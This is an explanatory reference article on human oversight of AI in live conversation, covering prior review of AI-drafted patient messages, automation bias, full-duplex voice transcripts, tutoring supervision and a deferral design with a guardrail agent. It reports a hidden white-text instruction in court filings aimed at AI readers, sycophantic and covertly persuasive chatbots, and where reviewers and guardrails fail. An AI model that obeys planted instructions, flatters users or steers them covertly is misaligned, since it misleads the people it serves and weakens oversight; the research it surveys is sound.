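# Human oversight of live AI conversation: what survives when outputs can no longer be checked before release

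## What does reviewing an output before release guarantee?

Human oversight of an AI system is the set of arrangements by which people check, correct or stop what the system produces. One of the most common is prior review, in which a person inspects an output and can change or refuse it before it takes effect. Prior review suits artifacts, meaning finished outputs such as letters, reports or blocks of code, because a person can inspect the whole output before anyone receives it. In live dialogue, whether spoken or typed, the system's words instead reach a person as the system produces them, and what comes next depends on what that person says.

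Medicine offers a close comparison because hospitals already use AI to draft replies to patients. Nearly 90% of US health systems offer a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their care team. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the patient's message arrives in the clinician's inbox with an AI-written reply beneath it, and the clinician either edits that reply or writes one from scratch. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

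Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and the AI's draft reply recommends rest and a routine appointment. The clinician reviewing it recognises a possible blood clot, deletes that advice and tells the patient to go to an emergency department today. The patient sees only the corrected reply. If the patient instead asks a voice assistant and it gives the same first answer, the patient hears the advice to rest before any clinician can review it. Someone who plays back the recording the next morning can still call, but the patient may already have spent the night following the advice.

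### Six guarantees

The usual name for what protected the letter's reader is "human review", and the name hides a good deal. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, argues that it can mean at least three different things: that the reviewer can see what matters, that the reviewer has a proper way to verify it, and that the approval stays attached to whatever the organisation eventually uses. A finer division helps in working out what live dialogue loses. The following list is this reference's own, not an established standard:

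1. The reviewer sees the whole output.
2. The check ends before the output affects anyone.
3. What reaches the recipient is what the reviewer approved.
4. The reviewer has time to think and to consult.
5. The reviewer can amend or refuse.
6. The decision leaves a record.

Any one of these can fail while the other five hold. Sight of the whole output fails, for example, if the review screen shows the body of the letter but not an attached leaflet with an outdated dose. The clinician then approves something that nobody has read in full. Hopkins describes a real case of concealed text, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* in Connecticut, in which a litigant hid tiny white lettering on a white background in court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that read the filings to agree with him. The trick achieved nothing because the court was not using AI to decide the filing, but a program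 could have read text in the file that a person would not have seen.

Timing fails if, say, the software automatically sends any draft left untouched for an hour, or if a nurse reads the draft's advice to the patient over the phone while the doctor is still checking it. Even an excellent correction comes too late for a patient who has already acted on the draft.

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dealt with a petition full of false citations, and the lawyer who filed it was referred to the Florida Bar. He explained that he normally has AI software research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation himself. This time, he said, he had done the checking but made his final edits in the wrong file, and so filed the AI's original. Hopkins uses the case to show that a good review gives no protection if a different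 version is released. The opinion supports a harsher reading, that the version he meant to file was also defective. The judges did not accept the mix-up as an excuse, and they pointed out that even the supposedly corrected petition omitted the controlling law, settled since at least 1979, under which they had no jurisdiction.

Time matters because checking often requires consulting something outside the document. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had certified nothing. Rereading the suspect pages would not have revealed any of this. The clinician with the letter would similarly need to open the patient's chart or ask a colleague, and the working day leaves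 little time for either. According to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, a US primary care physician receives almost 50 patient messages a day. People also defer more to an AI system's output the harder it is to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. So a shortage of time probably does the most damage on the messages that need the most checking.

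A reviewer may find an error but lack the power to fix it. The consultancy BCG notes that some organisations have policies requiring staff to accept the system's output. How reviewers make corrections also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, and telling the model how to revise its draft. Giving instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors, plausibly because each instruction produces a new text that someone has to read again.

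If the hospital keeps only the letter it sent, nobody can later tell whether the clinician rewrote the draft or approved it unchanged. The missing record harms later patients rather than the first one, because the hospital cannot see that its reviewers have stopped catching errors. BCG suggests a test that depends on records of reviewers' decisions: if trials before deployment showed errors in 20% of outputs and reviewers are flagging only 5%, something is probably wrong with the reviewing.

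### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an AI's output before, during or after delivery. In prior review, the person approves the output before it is delivered, whether it is a letter or, in some services, a single chat reply. Some laws have made this a duty. In live supervision, the person watches the exchange as it happens and can interrupt it or take it over. In retrospective review, the person examines a recording or transcript afterwards. Nearly all of a conversation takes place during delivery, whereas a letter has almost no such stage because it passes from the clinician's screen to the patient's in one step.

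The common labels for human oversight describe the person's position relative to the loop, not when the person acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines three: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. "In the loop" corresponds to approval before delivery, and "on the loop" to supervision during it. "Over the loop" fits review after delivery less well, because a reviewer can also read a single past conversation closely for the sake of the person who was in it.

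Each form of oversight has a weakness. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and at high volume reviewers start approving decisions without properly checking them. Monitoring causes less delay, but people become less vigilant over time, and they need some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people.

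### How good is the baseline?

Reviewers can miss errors, so it would be a mistake to measure live dialogue against a perfect reviewer. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, an evaluation of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that clinician-supervised drafting assumes the expert will detect every critical error before delivery. The main reason to doubt this assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software.

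Joshua Biro and colleagues tested the letter-reading case in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 patient messages each, with AI-generated replies to edit before "sending". The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Four of the 18 replies contained errors. One had a typing error in a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

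On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of participants sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, then, at most nine physicians sent the draft unedited while at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the draft and left the mistake in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

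The study is small. Its physicians came from one region, their patients were fictitious, and the miss rate is based on only four errors, which varied greatly in seriousness. The design also does not establish why the physicians missed errors so often. Biro and Ratwani mention automation bias, confirmation bias and complacency, but they draw these explanations from earlier human-factors research. Complacency is at least plausible, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, so a physician who checked less carefully would usually have had none to miss.

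Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but newer work on related tasks has produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, that advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the physicians were randomised, the difference can be attributed to the flawed advice, which was not possible in the patient-message study. However, the trial did not compare flawed advice with no advice, and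 the physicians were forming their own diagnoses rather than approving a draft.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians working through simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Experience helps somewhat. In a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

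In the patient-message study, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, even though a missing warning leaves nothing on the page to notice, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. People seem to be no worse at catching omissions than errors, though they are not very good at catching either. Fox and colleagues found a much wider gap in AI models set to check clinical notes, which were fairly good at noticing added or altered content but close to chance at noticing what was missing.

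There is also evidence that review helps a lot. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One guess at the reason for the contrast with the patient-message study is that a misheard word often leaves a sentence that looks wrong, while a language model's mistakes appear in fluent prose. Review also takes time, and physicians in another simulation by Biro's group needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each AI-written visit note.

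Clinicians can also discard a draft and start again without the patient ever learning that it existed, and they often do. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used 12% of the drafts in one health system and about 20% in another; in a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% over time. This filtering seems to remove many of the worse drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors and found 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians chose to use, against a comparison figure of 0.69. Filtering matters because some drafts are dangerous. In one simulated cancer-care study in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death.

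## What changes when the output is a conversation?

In live dialogue, clinicians cannot discard a bad draft, because most of the text does not yet exist when the patient starts reading or listening. Clinicians also have less time to check each reply, the boundaries between replies are less clear, and a reply's effect on a person depends on the rest of the exchange.

### The text does not exist in advance

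Suppose the patient with the swollen calf talks to a voice assistant instead of writing to the clinic. When the assistant asks about other symptoms, the patient might mention breathlessness, say that the swelling began before the flight, or reveal that they already take blood thinners. Each answer calls for different advice. If the patient could give ten materially different replies at every turn, the number of possible conversations would be ten after one turn, 100 after two, and ten billion after ten. Reading all ten billion at one minute each would take about 19,000 years.

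The figure is only an illustration. Many of these conversations would be nearly identical, and the patient will have only one of them. But no reviewer can know in advance which one, and language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even the same reply from the patient can lead to different answers. The model writes a new answer for each route through the conversation. Branching would be manageable if the answers were fixed, as in a telephone menu, where a person can approve every recording before anyone calls.

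A hospital can still approve the model's instructions before a conversation begins, but those instructions are a poor guide to what people will hear. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 US registered voters who used a custom-built chatbot for several months. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After testing the instructions on participants' earlier conversations, the researchers expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter the argument. But participants chose what to talk about, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it.

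Approving instructions is therefore a much weaker protection than approving a letter, because no one sees or approves the AI's words before they reach the patient.

### There is little time to check

People answer each other very quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed the gap between yes/no questions and their answers in video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages, and found a similar pattern in all of them. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, with a range from about 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

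These gaps are too short even for the speakers to work out a reply from scratch. Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that producing speech takes more than 600 milliseconds, so people must start preparing their answer before the other person has finished. A reviewer cannot start checking a sentence before the AI has produced it. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 20-word answer takes five seconds to read, about 24 times the average gap that Stivers and colleagues measured. The reviewer would need more time to think about the answer or open the patient's chart.

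Delays matter less in typed chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. One condition limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after an average delay of 92 seconds. Participants stayed for an average of 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 when the AI answered at full speed. A reviewer could read 55 words in about 14 seconds and have more than a minute left to think. The participants were paid, however, and people using a chatbot at home may be less patient.

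Without the restrictions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. A reviewer would need about 74 seconds just to read one. The unrestricted AI also made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Verifying them at one minute each would take about 37 minutes, while the median conversation in the researchers' first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

Lack of time also weakens the reviewer's power to amend or refuse. Once an assistant has said a bad sentence aloud, the clinician can only contradict it, and the patient has to decide which of them to believe.

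### The transcript has to be constructed

In typed chat, each message has a clear beginning and end. Earlier voice systems kept similar boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a response, and a third to convert that response into speech. The response therefore existed as text before anyone heard it. A later version processed audio within a single model but still waited for the user to stop speaking.

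GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex: it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares this to a telephone call, where both people can talk at once, rather than a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. The French developer Kyutai had already released a full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024, and Nvidia has built another on top of it.

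In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (August 2026), OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain that sound travels between the user's device and the voice model along a dedicated path, and every fragment of audio has to arrive on schedule. The engineers moved other work off this path, including web searches, harder reasoning by a separate model, and saving the conversation. A slow search can therefore delay its own result but not the speech.

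This design makes conversation smoother, but it leaves no natural point at which a reviewer could check everything the user hears. A reviewer could check the separate reasoning model's answer before the voice model received it, but not what the voice model said while the reasoning model was working, or the wording it then used to pass the answer on.

Other parts of ChatGPT, including the on-screen conversation and some of the safety software, still need separate messages, so a server has to divide continuous and sometimes overlapping speech into them. It uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is to speak, and builds a queue of messages from the result. The wording, timing and even the speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker's turn has lasted long enough. OpenAI also has safeguards that can act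 while the model is speaking.

Overlapping speech makes a conversation harder to review afterward. The server often records a substantial interruption as a separate message, but it may not do so when the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking. Suppose a patient says they will wait until Monday to have their calf checked, and the assistant murmurs "okay" over the last few words. The patient may hear this as agreement, but if the server treats it only as a sign of listening, someone who reads the transcript later may find no trace of it.

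Making a message final too early breaks the history into fragments and puts messages in an unstable order, while waiting too long delays every feature that depends on the transcript. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions. A speculative view holds the current best guess and is used for the text on the user's screen, which the app can update. An authoritative record of what was said is used for analytics logs, which need a final transcript.

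A hospital that keeps a copy of a letter has exactly what the patient received. A transcript of a full-duplex conversation, however, is a reconstruction, and its accuracy depends on how the server divided the speech and attributed it to speakers. An "authoritative" transcript is one that will no longer change, though it may still contain mistakes. Anyone following the conversation live reads text that may still change, and the final version arrives only after the patient has heard the words. An audio recording would preserve overlapping speech, but listening to it takes far longer than reading a transcript.

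When a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can handle, the system condenses the earlier part and continues from the shorter version. A complete transcript may then contain details the model no longer had when it gave its advice. A reviewer who sees that a patient mentioned blood thinners 40 minutes earlier might wrongly conclude that the model had taken them into account.

### A reply's effect depends on the exchange

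A reviewer could not learn everything from even a perfect transcript, because the same reply can affect people differently depending on what they have already said and heard. Persuasion research offers the most direct evidence on whether conversation has more influence than a fixed text. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI model. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them of a set position over two to ten turns. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word AI-written persuasive message.

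Conversations moved people more than static messages did. A static message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points further than the control group, and a conversation with the same model added 2.94 points. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The reason conversation worked better is less clear. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably received much more material than in a 200-word message. Models were also more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Giving a model information about the participant, such as their starting opinion or their age and politics, added only 0.43 points. This is evidence against the popular fear that AI persuades mainly by exploiting personal data. It doesn't show how much the back-and-forth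 matters, because a model without that information could still answer the person's objections.

Other researchers have found no advantage for conversation, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two preregistered experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. Participants either read a single AI-written message or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. Most versions changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and conversation did no better than a generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result, but the conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

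A null result on health advice is less certain. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned US adults who had never had bowel cancer screening to a chatbot, a single AI message, expert-written material or an unrelated text, and analysed results from 915 people. Both AI formats raised the intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for the expert material. The difference between the chatbot and the single message was not statistically significant, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. For stool tests, the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.05 points in favour of the message to 4.82 in favour of the chatbot, a range that includes an advantage as large as the one in the *Science* study. The interval for colonoscopy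 excludes an advantage that large, since it extended only 1.89 points in the chatbot's favour.

These experiments suggest that conversation is sometimes more persuasive than a fixed message, and that long exchanges full of claims are most likely to make a difference. Such exchanges may be rare in everyday use. In the universal basic income experiment, eight weeks of occasional hidden persuasion shifted views by only 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger.

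Conversation is hard to review even if it is not always more powerful than other kinds of output. Twenty replies may each be acceptable and still steadily push someone towards a bad decision. A reviewer who samples one reply will not see this, and waiting to review the whole conversation leaves it too late to prevent the harm.

### The user as overseer

The user is often the only person who sees every word of a live conversation. Users also have some advantages over an outside reviewer, because they know their own circumstances, can ask the system for an explanation, and can stop at any time. For example, if the assistant has misunderstood which leg hurts, the patient will notice before any clinician would.

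Users are much worse at judging claims about things they do not already know. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. When they restricted the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of claims, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from people having more time to think.

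People can also fail to notice that a system is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of its users reported any bias. The chat format alone was not enough to produce this increase, since 26.8% chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally, which was not significantly different from the search page.

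Noticing the influence does not necessarily help either. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one. Participants in Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation clearly recognised what the chatbot was doing, but their views still shifted. Even the hidden version made people slightly more likely to describe the chatbot as biased and less willing to recommend it. Users' combined reactions may therefore provide a weak warning, but that does little for a person who has already acted on the advice.

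The problem is worse when the system tells people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which readily endorsed their behaviour, and others to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The effect did not require live conversation. Among another 804 people who read a single response to an invented dispute, those shown a sycophantic response rated themselves about two points more in the right. The two results are hard to compare, because people may hold firmer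 views about their own conflicts than about invented ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real use. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were rated positively more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the potential for harm is not proof that harm occurred.

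The same study found around 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the message "wasn't me". A drafted message is an artifact, so these users could have reviewed and changed it before sending. But they were poorly placed to do so, because the long conversation that produced the draft had already shaped how they saw the situation.

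## Can a person approve what matters before it is said?

Designers of a conversational system can still have people review some of its output in advance. They can hold every reply until a person approves it (a human gate), keep consequential advice or actions out of the conversation until a person has reviewed them (deferral), or restrict the system to answers that people have already approved. Developers have tried all three, and each makes the system less useful in a different way.

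### Holding each reply for a reviewer

The most detailed test of having a person approve an AI's messages before they are sent comes from maths tutoring. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind and Eedi, an online maths platform, report a trial in five UK secondary schools. Pupils on Eedi work through short units of multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. During the trial, pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received help straight away.

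The researchers randomly assigned 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 to either see a prewritten hint about their particular mistake (91 pupils) or enter a typed chat (74 pupils). The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, under a human tutor's supervision. LearnLM drafted every message in the supervised chats, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had instructions to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. The pupils knew that tutors might use AI support, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

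Over seven weeks, LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and altered only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. Tutors most often edited messages because of pacing. LearnLM tended to keep questioning pupils who had already found the right answer, and one tutor described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Other edits made a message clearer or changed its tone.

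After the trial, the tutors checked the edits for safety problems and found no harmful content and only five factual errors (0.1% of all drafts). In one, LearnLM told a pupil who had answered "Impossible" that they had answered "Certain". The check covered only the 926 drafts that a tutor had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. Automation bias makes such lapses likely, but nobody knows how many there were.

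The pupils learned at least as well with the supervised AI as with a human tutor. When they retried the question they had got wrong, 93.0% succeeded after a supervised LearnLM chat, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next unit, the success rates were 66.2% for supervised LearnLM, 60.7% for human tutors and 56.2% for hints. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on that question is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to 12.4 points. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM, which may have improved their unassisted chats and narrowed the difference.

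These results show that having a person check an AI's messages before they are sent can work in a typed conversation without spoiling it. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so we can't tell how much the checking contributed.

### How many conversations can one reviewer handle?

A gate is only practical if a reviewer can keep up. Suppose that a reply is due every 60 seconds in each conversation and that a review takes 20 seconds. Dividing one by the other gives the most conversations that a single reviewer can serve:

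60 ÷ 20 = 3

Three is achievable only if the drafts arrive at perfectly even intervals. In practice several will sometimes arrive together, and some will take longer to check. A standard queueing model gives an idea of the effect. Assume that the user and the AI together take 40 seconds on average to produce the next draft, that a review takes 20 seconds on average, and that both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). The waits then look like this:

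| Conversations per reviewer | Average seconds from finished draft to delivery | Average seconds between replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 27 | 67 |
| 3 | 36 | 76 |
| 4 | 48 | 88 |
| 5 | 64 | 104 |
| 6 | 81 | 121 |

With three conversations, the reviewer already misses the 60-second target. With six, the reviewer is busy almost all the time, and each extra conversation adds nearly 20 seconds to everyone's wait. An overloaded reviewer may also shorten the queue by reading less carefully.

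McKee and colleagues measured something similar in an informal simulation after the trial. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. Each run ended when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a chat inactive for more than a minute. Tutors writing their own messages managed an average of 2.3 chats at once, and tutors supervising LearnLM managed 3.5. But supervised chats also lasted longer, an average of 5.1 minutes against 3.9, so the number of chats per hour rose by only 16%, from 35.4 to 41.2. At 3.5 chats each, a million pupils chatting at the same time would need about 286,000 tutors.

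The simulation also gives a rough estimate of the time per check. A typical supervised chat in the main trial had about eight turns. At 41.2 chats an hour, that means one message every 22 seconds if half the turns were the tutor's, or one every 11 seconds if all eight were. That is long enough to check a sentence about fractions, especially when the screen shows the correct answer. A clinician who has to open a patient's chart would need longer, and so could serve fewer people.

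The sum fails for speech because it accounts for the reviewer's workload but not for how long each reply can wait. If a voice assistant gives a 20-word answer every 15 seconds, and a reviewer needs five seconds to read each one, the sum again gives three conversations per reviewer. But even one conversation would fail, because every answer would come at least five seconds late, which is far too slow for speech.

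Hiring more reviewers would let the service handle more conversations, but each answer would still have to wait while somebody read it. Dividing an answer among several reviewers would shorten the wait a little, though none of them would see the whole answer. With a full-duplex system, there may be no finished answer to hold for review.

Human approval before release therefore suits typed exchanges in which people will tolerate a pause of about half a minute. The wage bill for reviewers grows with the number of conversations.

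### Keeping the advice out of the conversation

Deferral avoids the time limit by removing the part of the conversation that most needs human review and letting the rest run without a reviewer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version called g-AMIE, a restricted form of AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. This version interviews the patient by text but leaves the diagnosis and treatment plan to a physician, who can review the case later.

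The answer depends on what the system has to withhold, which Vedadi and colleagues call "individualized medical advice". They define it as either a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation suited to that patient's needs, including medication, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. g-AMIE could ask the patient with the swollen calf about the flight and breathlessness, but could not say that the cause might be a blood clot.

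A case passes through the following steps:

1. g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's medical history, updating a summary before each reply.
2. It draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions that help to choose between them.
3. It gives the patient a summary to correct, invites final questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
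4. A separate component writes a structured medical note and drafts a message to the patient containing the proposed diagnosis and next steps.
5. A physician reads the note next to the full transcript, edits the note and the message as needed, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the interview, a second AI component called the guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the agent detects individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient does not wait too long.

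The note follows the SOAP format, which many physicians already use. Its four parts cover what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The researchers interviewed ten physicians while designing the review screen, and all of them preferred this format. They also wanted access to the whole conversation so they could check the note against what the patient had said.

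Deferral lets the physician check the advice as if it were a letter, reading the whole message before the patient does, with time to change or refuse it. But only software checks the questions and reassurances in the interview itself, and the physician's control over the advice depends on that software recognising advice when it appears.

Recognising it is not always easy. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations to test the guardrail agent, and initially agreed on 80% of them. The model behind the agent matched the final labels about 96% of the time. Those labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most often, which may have made the task look more clear-cut than it is.

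#### How well did deferral work?

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented medical cases, which actors played in text consultations. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages. More experienced physicians reviewed every case without knowing whether a person or an AI system had conducted the interview, and independent physicians then rated the results.

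g-AMIE gave no individualized advice in 90.0% of consultations. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants achieved 91.7%, and the physicians 71.7%. Raters judged that 15% of the physicians' consultations "definitely" contained advice, compared with 5% for the other clinicians and none for g-AMIE. One physician, for example, told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that a blood test was on order before the reviewer had approved it. g-AMIE's lapses were milder, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one person rated each consultation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

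g-AMIE also produced better material for the reviewers. According to an automated comparison with the known answers, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. After review, the independent raters approved of the overall quality of g-AMIE's cases 68.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% and 43.3% for the same two groups.

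The reviewers added less than one might expect. They authorised g-AMIE's patient message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved its diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, whereas editing tended to improve the human clinicians' diagnoses. The independent raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in just half.

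This result makes it harder to justify prior review by its accuracy. If the draft is better than what the reviewer would have written, an average edit may do harm. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression towards the mean could explain part of the pattern, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Some edits also served purposes that the ratings may not have rewarded, such as shortening a long note or preparing it for billing. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and their changes improved its recommendations for follow-up. Preventing rare disasters may be the best reason to keep review, but sixty cases are too few to show whether it does so.

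Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, not from a group in the same experiment. In follow-up interviews with seven reviewers, the physicians described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for several audiences at once. g-AMIE's notes were also longer than the clinicians'.

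Vedadi and colleagues, all Alphabet employees, warn against reading the study as a contest between AI and doctors. The procedure was unfamiliar to the clinicians, who had no training in it, and it suits an AI system better. Physicians usually learn to link taking a history to making a diagnosis, so they may find it unnatural to take a history without sharing a diagnosis. The patients were actors, and typed consultations leave out much of what happens in a clinic.

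#### What does deferral cost?

The patient leaves the conversation without the answer they came for. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities. A person who only wants to know whether to see a doctor learns little until the physician's message arrives.

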